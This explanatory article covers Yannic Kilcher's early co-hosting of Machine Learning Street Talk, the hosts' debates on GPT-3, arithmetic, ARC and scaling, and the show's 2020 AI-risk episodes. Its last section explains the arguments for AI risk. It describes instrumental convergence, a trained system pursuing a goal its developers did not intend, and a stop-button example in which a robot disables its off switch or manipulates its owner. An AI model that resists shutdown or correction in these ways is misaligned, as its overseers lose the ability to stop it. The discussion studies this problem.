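# Yannic Kilcher as an early co-host of Machine Learning Street Talk

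## What part did Kilcher play in the show, and when did it shrink?

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a technical podcast and YouTube channel about artificial intelligence, and most of its episodes are long interviews with researchers. It began in April 2020, and one of its first three hosts was Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher in Zurich who already ran a YouTube channel explaining research papers. Kilcher was on most of the show's panels in 2020 and apparently on fewer in 2021, and by mid-2022 his name rarely appeared in the episode notes. Outside the show, he later became known for OpenAssistant, an open-source alternative to ChatGPT, and GPT-4chan, a text generator he trained on posts from the message board 4chan.

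Three terms come up often on MLST. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, which lets it generate text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system that can do most intellectual tasks people can. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

### The first hosts

Kilcher posted his first paper videos in 2017, during his doctorate at ETH Zurich. In an interview for DagsHub's *Simplifying Complex Ideas with Yannic Kilcher*, he said he started because he had to read some obscure papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) anyway, and thought a video might help anyone else who had to read them. He also thought YouTube had plenty for beginners but very little to help students get from a university course to current research. For a long time he got perhaps a hundred views. He got more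 with his video on *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. When the pandemic slowed life down, he decided to upload every day alongside his doctorate, and his audience grew.

The first episode of Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) came out on 24 April 2020. According to the episode notes, the show was a joint project of "Three YouTubers": Tim Scarfe of Machine Learning Dojo, Connor Shorten of Henry AI Labs, and Kilcher. They planned to discuss the latest AI work every week. Four guests joined them for the first recording, including Keith Duggar, who later became a regular host.

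Their subject was POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), an algorithm that generates problems and solutions together. POET keeps a collection of simulated obstacle courses, each with an agent that is learning to cross it. It periodically alters some courses to make new ones, discards those that are too easy or too hard for its current agents, and tries agents from one course on another. An agent that has trained on several easier courses may be able to cross one that an agent trained on it from scratch cannot, and nobody has to plan the sequence. In their notes, the hosts drew the general lesson that it may be better to let the machine work out what to learn next, because the best order might look wrong to a person. Kenneth Stanley, one of the researchers behind POET, was a guest on the show the following January.

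The feed has 15 episodes from April to July 2020. The notes for eight of them identify the hosts, each time as Scarfe, Shorten and Kilcher. In May the hosts asked listeners whether they preferred group discussions, interviews with experts, or "chats between the three of us". Shorten's name last appears on 24 June, in an interview with Facebook researchers about translating programming languages. Duggar's name next appears on 7 September, in an episode on that summer's British exam-grading scandal, and he was a regular from then on.

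The familiar trio of Scarfe, Duggar and Kilcher was the line-up in autumn 2020. The third founding host was Shorten, and Duggar appeared on the first day as a guest.

### On air

Many early episodes open with short talks in which the hosts explain the paper under discussion before the guest appears, and Kilcher usually gave one of them. In May 2020, before an interview with Harri Valpola of the company Curious AI, he spent about twelve minutes on a paper about planning in reinforcement learning. In June he summarised the GPT-3 paper in about eight minutes, in a chapter whose title includes the nickname "Light-speed", which was still in use in April 2021. Nobody explains the nickname in the notes, but it fits his role of explaining long papers in a few minutes.

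Kilcher had a lot of practice explaining papers. He told DagsHub that he could read a straightforward paper twice and feel ready to explain it, and that he recorded mostly in a single take. He liked to sleep between reading and recording because the explanation then flowed better. MLST also drew on his own channel. The notes for the episodes on POET, on a reinforcement-learning method called CURL and on translating programming languages refer listeners to his videos about the same papers. His video on translating programming languages had already passed 120,000 views.

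The interview of 14 September 2020 with Mathilde Caron of Facebook's AI research lab is typical of the research episodes. Caron had co-written a paper on SwAV, a method for training vision systems on unlabelled images. Earlier contrastive methods altered an image in two ways, such as by cropping or recolouring it, and trained a network to produce similar descriptions of the two copies and dissimilar descriptions of different images. This required a very large number of pairwise comparisons. SwAV instead sorts images into clusters and trains the network to predict each copy's cluster from the other copy, which the paper calls a "swapped" prediction. It also replaces the two full-size views with a mix of crops at different resolutions, which gives the network more to compare with little extra computation. A standard network trained this way reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a widely used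 test of image recognition.

Kilcher opened that episode with a probability puzzle. Scarfe introduced the topic for about seven minutes, and Kilcher then gave his own take in just over a minute. Sayak Paul and Ayush Thakur, who had written an article about SwAV, then joined them in questioning Caron for over an hour. They spent about twelve minutes on whether clustering is a natural approach to the problem. Later they asked about reproducing her code and whether the method needs the whole dataset to set its clusters.

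The notes usually don't show which of these questions came from Kilcher, because they give chapter titles and times but only occasionally name a speaker. For most episodes they show only that he was present and what the panel discussed. Four days after the Caron interview, he and Scarfe talked to Alex Stenlake about kernel methods, an older family of techniques that compare data points as if in a space of many more dimensions. One chapter is titled "Yannic clever insight from this discussion", but the notes do not record the insight. A rare exception is an October 2020 conversation with the philosopher Rebecca Roache about friendship and social media. The panel was discussing whether merely contemplating an objectionable idea can be wrong, and the chapter title attributes a position to him: "Yannic: contemplating is a form of speaking".

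Kilcher also appeared on camera on MLST. His paper videos had featured only his voice, and he told DagsHub that he began wearing aviator sunglasses around the time the show started. Convincing deepfakes then needed many hours of footage, so he hoped the glasses would make him a slightly harder target. By November 2023, he said on the Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023), a single picture was enough, and the glasses had become branding.

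### Counting his appearances

The table below gives a rough count of Kilcher's episodes, based on the official feed. An episode counts if, according to its notes, he was on it. Passing references to him, such as a chapter on the show's history in Stanley's episode, do not count.

| Period | Episodes | Notes place Kilcher on the episode | Notes list a panel without him | Notes list no panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
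| April–July 2020 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| September–December 2020 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| 2021 (036 to 060) | 25 | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| January to 16 June 2022 (061 to 077) | 17 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Kilcher's involvement peaked in autumn 2020, when he took part in 17 of the 21 episodes. Scarfe took part in all 21 and Duggar in 14, so by this measure Kilcher was the second most regular host. Three of the four episodes Kilcher missed were September conversations between Scarfe and Duggar, sometimes joined by Stenlake, with no outside guest. The fourth was the December interview with the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

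The drop from 17 to 8 to 1 probably exaggerates the decline, because many of the later episode notes don't list participants, which makes the later figures minimums. Every episode from autumn 2020 has a list, but about half of those from 2021 and most from the first half of 2022 have none. If Kilcher was on all the unlisted panels in 2021, his total for that year would be 20 of 25, which is hardly a decline.

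A fairer comparison uses only the episodes that explicitly list their participants. Kilcher is on 17 of 21 such lists in autumn 2020, 5 of 10 in 2021 and 1 of 4 in early 2022. (The other three episodes credited to him in 2021 are based on chapter titles, such as "Yannic Intro" in the adversarial examples episode.) These samples are small, especially the last, but like the raw count, they suggest that he appeared less often over time. It is hard to tell how much less.

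Kilcher's role seems to have shrunk most sharply from February 2021. He is on three of the five episodes released in January 2021. His name appears on only one of the next nine, numbers 041 to 049, an episode about Microsoft's Bonsai platform that the panel had recorded in December 2020. He returned for three episodes in April and May 2021, interviews with Christian Szegedy of Google, Hadi Salman of MIT and the Oxford physicist Bob Coecke. His name appears on only two of the 24 episodes after that, the interviews with Ben Goertzel, a longtime advocate of AGI, on 11 August 2021 and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, on 22 February 2022. Part of the gap between those two is because MLST released nothing between mid-September 2021 and early January 2022.

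Kilcher's community still overlapped with the show's. Six days after the Bengio episode, MLST released a conversation with Alexander Mattick, whom it introduced in the notes as a leading voice in "Yannic's Discord community". In the same notes, MLST invited listeners to join its own new Discord server.

### The changing credits

The show's description of itself also changed, but more slowly than its panels. The earliest of the three versions, on an undated Pocket Casts page, describes Machine Learning Street Talk as a channel "managed by" Kilcher, Scarfe and Duggar, in that order. The idea of a founding trio may well come from this wording. It leaves out Shorten, who was still appearing in late June 2020, and gives Scarfe and Duggar the title "Dr." but not Kilcher. Charlie You (2020), in *Yannic Kilcher*, introduced him as a PhD candidate on 24 November 2020, and an MLST episode on 1 May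 2021 had a chapter called "DR KILCHER'S PHD HAT". The "managed by" description therefore most likely dates from the second half of 2020 or the first months of 2021.

In the second version, Scarfe and Duggar run the show, "with regular appearances from Dr. Yannic Kilcher". The newest episode on that copy of the feed is number 77, dated 16 June 2022. Number 78, with Noam Chomsky, came out on 8 July, so the copy must date from the three weeks between. The wording could be up to a year or so older, since it already calls Kilcher "Dr." By June 2022, the notes had listed him on only one episode that year, which suggests that "regular" overstated how often he appeared.

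The third version of the show's description, on an Apple Podcasts page whose newest episode is from 31 December 2025, leaves out Kilcher. It lists Scarfe as running Machine Learning Street Talk, with regular appearances by Duggar. Someone removed Kilcher's name between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2025, but the date is difficult to narrow down. Vaidyanathan (2023), in *Machine Learning Street Talk appearance*, a post from a University of Waterloo research group whose member had been a guest, called MLST a podcast by Scarfe, but the post's description also leaves out Duggar, so it is weak evidence about Kilcher.

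Other people went on calling him a co-host for some time. Weights & Biases' *AMA with Yannic Kilcher, ML & AI Content Creator* announces a question-and-answer session on 18 November and calls him chief technology officer of a startup and co-host of ML Street Talk. It gives no year, but it lists a PhD for him, so it cannot be earlier than November 2021. By then he had appeared only occasionally in the notes for months.

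### DeepJudge, and the question of why

The startup was DeepJudge, which builds search and language tools for lawyers. The company lists Kilcher as co-founder and chief technology officer, and says its other founders also have ETH doctorates. He has said it began more or less at random. Doctoral students had to collect course credits, and he and others took a class called Building a Robot Judge. Legal work turned out to be full of unsolved problems that current language technology looked able to handle.

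The main product searches a law firm's own documents, which can number in the hundreds of millions. It combines keyword search with search by meaning, because the latter handles names badly. Kilcher explained on the Super Data Science Podcast that a model can identify an unfamiliar name only as a name, so it tends to return a different one. He said much of the rest of the job is routine engineering, such as handling duplicates, protecting confidentiality, and getting software to run on a client's own machines.

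The company first comes up on MLST in the Coecke episode of 19 May 2021, whose notes include a segment called "Kilcher is in a startup". Only two later episodes in the feed up to June 2022 have notes that show him on the panel. Neither Kilcher nor Scarfe appears to have publicly linked this change to the company or given any other reason for it. The closest thing to an explanation is a remark Kilcher made in November 2023, when a listener asked how he managed both a YouTube channel and a company. He answered that once other people's jobs depend on you, "it becomes harder to keep other things going". He did not mention MLST, and his appearances had become less frequent more than two years earlier.

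Kilcher was still interested in talking to researchers. On 22 February 2022, the day the Bengio episode came out, he posted an update about author interviews on his own channel. The channel gave him another place to hold such conversations, but that does not explain his smaller part in MLST either.

There is no clear sign that he came back. His name isn't in the titles of any of the hundred episodes that Machine Learning Street Talk released between October 2024 and early November 2026. Titles usually name the guest but not the interviewers, so they would not show whether he occasionally joined the panel. Mattick, from Kilcher's Discord community, returned as a guest in September 2026.

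## What did the hosts make of GPT-3, scaling and intelligence?

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 at the end of May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a paper by Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. MLST covered GPT-3 in an episode on 6 June and returned to it repeatedly that autumn.

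The title refers to few-shot learning. Until then, people usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, they could put a few worked examples and a new case in the prompt and let the model continue the text, without changing its parameters. "One-shot" means a single example, and "zero-shot" means an instruction with no examples. The prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The hosts explained in the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *OpenAI GPT-3* (2020) that anyone who wanted GPT-3 to classify customer reviews had to fit both the sample reviews and the new one into that space.

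GPT-3 got 4% of four-digit additions right with no examples, 14% with one and 25.5% with several. Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples taught the model something new or only indicated which of its existing skills to use.

### Reasoning or recall?

Scarfe, Kilcher and Shorten spent about five minutes of the June episode on "Is GPT-3 reasoning?", eight on "Can GPT-3 do math?" and nearly ten on "Memorization machines" and interpretability. In the maths chapter they used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They had already applied it to deep learning in two episodes in May.

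Arithmetic is a good test because a person who knows the method can add numbers they have never seen, while a person who has only memorised a table can't. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 2,000 random problems of each type, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Digits in each number | Addition correct | Subtraction correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
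| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" checked for memorisation by searching GPT-3's training data for the three-digit test problems, written either with a plus or minus sign or in words. The search found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the additions right, so even if it had memorised all 17 matches, they would account for only about 1% of its correct additions. Many of its wrong answers also looked like failures to carry a 1, which is an error in calculating an answer rather than recalling one.

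This is good evidence that GPT-3 wasn't simply looking up three-digit sums, but weaker evidence that it had learned to add. The search could miss sums in other formats, such as tables, and it didn't cover two-digit problems. There are only about 10,000 two-digit additions, so the perfect score on those could be partly recall. The steep fall at four digits is also hard to explain if GPT-3 was using a general method. Someone who added column by column and got about one column in 14 wrong would get 80% of three-digit sums right, about 75% of four-digit sums and 69% of five-digit sums. GPT-3 got only 25% right at four digits and 10% at five.

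That fall may mean that GPT-3 never learned the operation. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) takes this view, but its experiment also points to a less fundamental cause, the way numbers are split up in the input. The researchers trained GPT-2, a smaller predecessor, on sums with the numbers broken down into separate digits, and concluded that models of this type can learn addition and subtraction. Without the breakdown, GPT-2 did very poorly on four- and five-digit numbers. GPT-3's tokenizer also splits long numbers in irregular places. However, separating the digits in GPT-3's prompt, without further training, made its results worse.

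*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, also reports that their accuracy at arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers appear in text. Machine Learning Street Talk interviewed Yasaman Razeghi, who had found this pattern, in April 2022, and said in its notes that models do well on reasoning tasks only because they memorise the data. The correlation doesn't establish that, because a model that was learning a method from examples would probably also do better on the numbers that appeared most often in them.

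Brown and colleagues had better evidence of learning from the prompt in a test with scrambled words. They put random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 for the original. It succeeded about 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. Text like this is presumably rare on the web, so GPT-3 seems to have picked up at least part of the task from the prompt. But its failures without examples could mean that the instruction was unclear. It could almost never spell a word backwards, even with many examples.

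Before the episode, Kilcher covered the paper in an hour-long video, *GPT-3*, posted on 29 May. After the question-answering results, he spent almost six minutes on a section called "What I think is happening", and he later spent nearly seven minutes on arithmetic. In the MLST episode, Scarfe spent six minutes going through viewers' comments on the video. Neither the video's outline nor the episode notes include Kilcher's conclusions about reasoning and recall.

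### Chollet's measure of intelligence

On 19 June MLST turned to a paper that offered a different way to frame the dispute, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google. Kilcher had started a series of videos on it on 2 June. Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program may play better than any person yet be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher when it copes with tasks very unlike any it has met, and lower when it needed more prior knowledge or practice to do so.

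Chollet also made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of 1,000 hand-made puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids with coloured squares, and a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the rule might move every blue square to the bottom edge. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares this to few-shot learning, with the pairs as training examples. The puzzles use no language and as little learned knowledge as possible, so that people and machines start on more equal terms. The data-science site Kaggle ran a three-month ARC competition in 2020.

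It isn't obvious what Chollet's definition implies for GPT-3. If only the prompt counts as experience, GPT-3 learned to unscramble words fairly efficiently, from 100 examples. If the training text counts too, GPT-3 had far more experience than any person could get in a lifetime, and its skills look like the kind Chollet says can come from enough training data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that Chollet's definition covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of it.

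Scarfe, Duggar and Kilcher returned to Chollet on 7 September, responding to his second interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. They spent about 17 minutes on his comments on GPT-3 before discussing his view of intelligence. Scarfe and Duggar discussed ARC again nine days later, without Kilcher.

### Saba and the missing information

Walid Saba, the guest on 4 November, objected to the whole approach. He had worked for many years on natural language understanding, mostly in the older tradition that represents knowledge as logic and explicit rules. According to the show's notes, he thought the key problem was missing information, not how much data a model needs or how well it generalises.

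Saba's argument starts from the fact that speakers leave out what they expect listeners to know. "Mary enjoyed a sandwich", a sentence the panel later tried on GPT-3, doesn't mention eating. Listeners add it because they know that a sandwich is food and that people normally enjoy food by eating it. If Mary enjoyed a film, the missing verb would be "watching". Saba thinks understanding a sentence means recovering what the speaker left out. He argues that a program that learns only from text can't do this because, in the words of one chapter title, "The information is not in the data". He thinks a machine needs an explicit ontology, a catalogue of the kinds of things in the world and what can happen to them.

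The best reply is that information missing from one sentence may be present in others. Recipes, restaurant reviews and children's stories all mention people eating sandwiches. A model predicting the next word in millions of such texts will make fewer errors if it connects sandwiches with eating. To rule this out, Saba would have to show that the relevant knowledge is missing from the whole body of text. That is a much stronger claim, and it is most plausible for facts so obvious that hardly anyone writes them down.

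When Saba returned to MLST in 2022, he made a second argument. He said that because there are infinitely many possible sentences, training on text is like trying to memorise infinity with a big lookup table. This is a sound objection to a model that only stores text, but not to one that has learned rules it can apply to new sentences, so the disagreement again depends on how GPT-3 did its three-digit sums.

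### "We have changed our minds"

Machine Learning Street Talk released *#029 GPT-3, Prompt Engineering, Trading, AI Alignment, Intelligence* (2020) four days after the Saba episode. In it, Scarfe, Duggar and Kilcher talked to Connor Leahy, an engineer at the German AI company Aleph Alpha and a founder of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. One 13-minute chapter is called "GPT-3, we have changed our minds".

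The notes don't specify who had changed their mind or why. "We" suggests that at least some of the hosts had, and they had probably become more impressed. The next two chapters are about prompt engineering, the craft of wording a prompt to get better results, and whether it could be a new kind of software development. The notes to the Saba episode, published that same week, also praise GPT-3's "incredible power" to do tasks from a few examples. By then the hosts had been trying GPT-3 themselves, which may have changed their minds, but none of this shows whether Kilcher had changed his.

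The post *Common Deep Learning Critique "It's just memorization"* paraphrases a podcast conversation in which Leahy said he used to believe that bigger models simply memorised more. Then he read the GPT-3 paper and noticed that the model had seen most of its training data only once. Because the model still had wide knowledge, he concluded that it could learn a whole concept from a single exposure. This inference is a bit hasty, because many documents repeat the same facts, so a model can see a fact many times even if it sees each document once. But seeing most of the data only once is evidence against the idea that the model memorised text by going over it repeatedly.

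### Trying it out

On 28 November MLST released *We Got Access To GPT-3!*, a special edition of almost four hours in which the hosts used GPT-3 on screen and interviewed Leahy, Saba and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning. The chapter list gives the tests but not GPT-3's answers, and the podcast version leaves most of them out.

The hosts began with sorting in Python. They then tried "character analogies", in a chapter that also names Melanie Mitchell, a researcher known for puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" After that came a substitution cipher, in which a fixed rule swaps each letter for another, and a prompt that set GPT-3 up to act like a database. Another 36 minutes of trials near the end included scrambled words, binary encoding, a reasoning puzzle about red shirts, and "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase". The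 trophy sentence comes from a well-known type of test. If it continues "because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if it continues "because it is too small", "it" means the suitcase, and the reader has to know how containers work to tell which.

The OpenAI paper suggests what to expect on similar tasks. GPT-3 scored 65% on 374 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, such as "audacious is to boldness as...", while applicants averaged 57%. These analogies are between words, though, and the web may contain many old exam questions. Letter puzzles and ciphers should be harder, because GPT-3 processes text as tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, rather than as individual letters. Its near-total failure to reverse words fits that explanation.

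Demonstrations like these show little about what GPT-3 can do, because a single failure may come from a bad prompt and a single success from luck. The hosts had discussed GPT-3's sensitivity to prompts three weeks earlier. A fair test needs many new problems and a scoring rule chosen in advance, as in the arithmetic experiments.

The database prompt led to a more theoretical exchange with Leahy, in a chapter that includes the phrase "pattern matching is Turing complete". A system is Turing complete if it can, in principle, carry out any computation, and some simple systems can do this by repeatedly matching and replacing strings of symbols. So calling GPT-3 a pattern matcher doesn't by itself show that it can't reason. Nor does the Turing completeness of such systems show that GPT-3 can reason, because it assumes unlimited steps and memory, and GPT-3's prompt was limited to 2,048 tokens.

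### Leahy and Marcus on scaling

Leahy's change of mind was part of a larger debate about the scaling hypothesis: the claim that larger models, more data and more computation are enough, or nearly enough, to produce AGI. Its main empirical support in 2020 came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. With enough data, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a very regular way:

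L = (K/N)^0.076

Here K is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The improvement is dependable, but at that rate halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the formula to GPT-3 meant extrapolating by a factor of more than 100. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, but said it would have to eventually.

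This law alone doesn't establish the scaling hypothesis, because low loss isn't the same as intelligence. The GPT-3 results show how loosely the two can be connected. By the formula, the full GPT-3 should have about 18% lower loss than OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model, yet accuracy on three-digit addition rose from below 10% to 80% between the two. A supporter of scaling can argue that small gains in prediction sometimes bring large new abilities. A skeptic can reply that nobody could have inferred the 80% from the curve, so the curve doesn't guarantee that general reasoning will follow.

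Leahy favoured scaling. When he first joined the panel, on 1 November, the conversation moved from the scaling hypothesis to his belief in 2017 that deep learning was dead, and then to a chapter called "Why is GPT-3 as intelligent as a human". He expected AGI soon, which was one reason he worried about AI risk. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, the interviewer later introduced him with someone else's description of him as an absolutist about deep learning. Leahy was most impressed that GPT-3 had, in his view, learned to learn quickly without any change in architecture. If size alone had produced that ability, larger models might be able to do more.

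Marcus thought the architecture was the problem. The special edition has separate interviews with him and Leahy rather than a debate, but he set out his view in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). He said that current systems can't really tell what makes sense, that models like GPT-3 are "not actually the right solution", and that their toxicity problem would never be solved. He wanted researchers to stop putting all their attention on them. In OpenAI's own tests, people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, but fluent writing wouldn't have changed his mind, because a convincing article can still get its facts wrong.

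Leahy and Marcus mainly disagreed about what GPT-3's errors meant. Leahy could treat them as the weaknesses of a model that was still too small, and Marcus as signs that it lacked something no amount of text would supply. It would take later and larger models to settle the question, at least for particular skills.

### Arithmetic, ARC and scaling in 2026

Models have become far better at arithmetic since GPT-3, but without tools they still make mistakes on long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most made a noticeable number of errors by 20 digits, and all did worse as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini that could run code. That version usually computed the sum in Python, and its errors came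 from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

Most errors were of two kinds. Sometimes a model misaligned the two numbers, which seems to be related to how it splits digits into tokens. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. In other cases a model carried wrongly where a column added up to 9 or 10. These carrying errors were largely independent of each other, as one would expect from a method that occasionally slips at random. That is closer to real addition than GPT-3's sudden collapse in accuracy at four digits. Bie and colleagues found that larger models generally did better, but they doubt that scale alone will remove the errors.

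Results on ARC favour the models more strongly. According to *PotARCin* (2026), reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have nearly saturated the original benchmark, and the benchmark's makers have released two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The remaining question about the first version is how robust this success is, since a model might produce the right grid without having a rule it can use elsewhere. *PotARCin* therefore tests whether models can apply the same rule in closely related tasks.

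Researchers still use power laws to plan training, but they are more cautious about how far the laws extend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor below which the loss can't fall, and treats each law as a description only of the range in which it was measured. It also stresses balancing model size against data, because a model too small for its data can't represent everything in it, and one too large has parameters that never get enough training.

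## How did the show treat AI risk while Kilcher was on the panel?

In the last three months of 2020, MLST covered two kinds of AI risk. Three October episodes dealt with harm that social media might already be doing. Three more, in November and December, dealt at least partly with whether people could control an AGI. One guest, Connor Leahy, thought AI would go wrong by default, while another, the Turkish AGI researcher Eray Özkural, thought such warnings were fear-mongering. Kilcher was on the panel for all six episodes, but the show's notes don't attribute any question or objection about AGI risk to him. He gave his opinion in a 2023 interview, but that doesn't show what he thought in 2020.

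### The Social Dilemma

*The Social Dilemma* is a 2020 Netflix documentary in which former employees of technology companies describe how social networks hold people's attention and influence their behaviour. Machines don't need to be very intelligent to cause this kind of harm. If a company trains its feed to maximise the time people spend on the site, the feed may promote whatever makes them angry, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

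In the first episode, on 3 October, Scarfe, Kilcher and the machine-learning YouTuber Zak Jost discussed the film with Andy Smith, a cybersecurity expert. They covered addiction, fake news, polarization and censorship. One chapter is about "differential realities", the worry that people who see different feeds will stop agreeing on basic facts.

Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was the guest on the second part of Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Social Dilemma* (2020). That conversation was more about remedies, and included almost seven minutes on making the algorithms open source. Publishing the code would let outsiders check how a feed ranks posts. They might not learn much, though, because a feed's behaviour also depends on the trained model and on data about its users.

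Rebecca Roache, the philosopher in the episode *The Social Dilemma Part 3* (2020), took a less worried view than the film's. She thought social media and echo chambers looked less threatening to friendship on closer inspection. The panel also asked her when it is right to silence people. Kilcher held that contemplating is a form of speaking, which could mean that thoughts deserve the same protection as speech, or that they are open to the same blame.

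### Leahy's argument

Leahy spoke to Scarfe, Stenlake and Kilcher on 1 November. According to the notes to *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm* (2020), he called alignment "philosophy with a deadline". He compared AGI to climate change, but with harder problems, less time and worse consequences.

The "fire alarm" analogy comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A fire alarm tells people about a fire and also makes it socially acceptable to leave the building, whereas people who only smell smoke may see everyone else sitting still and stay. Yudkowsky thinks no event will do this for AGI, so anyone who waits for general agreement will wait too long. He had discussed this and several of Leahy's other topics with the podcaster Sam Harris in MIRI's *AI* in 2018.

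The argument that AI is dangerous by default starts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. If programmers reversed the scoring in a strong chess program, the same search that finds winning moves would find losing ones.

The next step is instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek them. A capable system with a badly specified goal could therefore be dangerous even if the goal sounds harmless, because it would have reason to acquire resources that people need and to prevent people from correcting it.

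One weakness is that the orthogonality thesis only covers which combinations of goals and abilities are possible. Developers train a system's goals and abilities together and reject versions that behave badly, so the goals aren't random. People also judge ability partly by goals, and nobody would call a robot an excellent cleaner if it injured the cat while vacuuming. Four months before Leahy's episode, Wiblin and Harris talked with Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, about how goals and abilities are entangled, in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020).

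The usual reply is that good behaviour in training may not last. Leahy and the panel spent about three minutes on this problem, in chapters on "mesa optimisation" and on inner and outer alignment. Outer alignment means rewarding the right thing, and inner alignment means the system learns to pursue it. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that does its own optimising, possibly for a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

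One chapter title refers to humans as "misaligned AI", after a standard example of misalignment. Evolution favoured people who had more children, partly by making sex enjoyable. Once people invented contraception, they could enjoy sex without having children. Someone who had watched only our distant ancestors would have had trouble predicting this. The example is more worrying the less developers can test a system in the situations it will later face, and they can't safely test whether it would seize control if it had the chance.

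The panel also discussed whether large corporations are intelligent systems with no stop function. Leahy later described AI risk in similar terms in Inverted Passion's *Artificial general intelligence is risky by default*, as a principal-agent problem in which one party relies on another whose interests differ, as shareholders do with managers. Societies restrain companies with laws, courts and competition, which can make the comparison reassuring. Companies are also limited because they consist of people, who work at human speed and can refuse orders or report crimes, while an AI system might have none of those human limits.

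### The stop button

The panel spent nine minutes on utility functions and the stop-button problem, and returned to the problem later. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent that follows it chooses the action with the highest expected value.

In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, recorded around 2022, Leahy explained the problem using the example of a robot he sends to fetch coffee. If he tries to switch it off on the way, the robot stops him because it can't deliver the coffee while it is off. It doesn't need a will to live to do this. He told the same story in June 2023 on the podcast Clearer Thinking, as his "old school answer" to people who say we could simply turn a dangerous AI off.

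Suppose the robot values coffee at 10 and shutdown at 0, and expects someone to stop it half the time. If it leaves the button alone, its expected value is half of 10, or 5. If it disables the button, it gets 10 minus whatever value it loses by doing so, so it gains whenever that loss is below 5. More generally, disabling the button is worthwhile when the loss is less than the chance of being stopped multiplied by the value of the coffee. For a robot that expects to be stopped 1% of the time, the limit is 0.1.

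An obvious fix is to make shutdown worth 10 as well. The robot then has no reason to disable the button, but it may have a reason to press it, because pressing a button is easy and fetching coffee can fail. The table is based on a 90% chance of getting the coffee if nobody stops the robot, and a 1-point penalty for disabling the button.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Press the button |
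|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 10 |

If shutdown is worth 0, the robot disables the button. If shutdown is worth 10, the robot switches itself off, or, if it can't reach the button, it could do something alarming to make its owner press it. A value of 8 seems to work, but only while the other numbers stay the same. If the coffee machine breaks and the chance of success falls to 50%, leaving the button alone is worth 6.5, while pressing it is still worth 8. If the robot instead finds a way to disable the button without losing any value, doing so is worth 9, which is also more than leaving it alone.

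The designers could keep adjusting the value of shutdown so that it always equals the value the robot expects from carrying on. The robot would then gain nothing by disabling or pressing the button. But it would also have no reason to keep the button working. If it knocked a wire loose, it wouldn't spend any effort repairing the wire or telling anyone.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has instead proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that the plan is harmful and worth −10. Disabling the button and going ahead has an expected value of 2, even with no penalty for doing so. If the owner knows which case it is and presses the button only when the plan is harmful, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 6, so the robot has a reason to keep it working.

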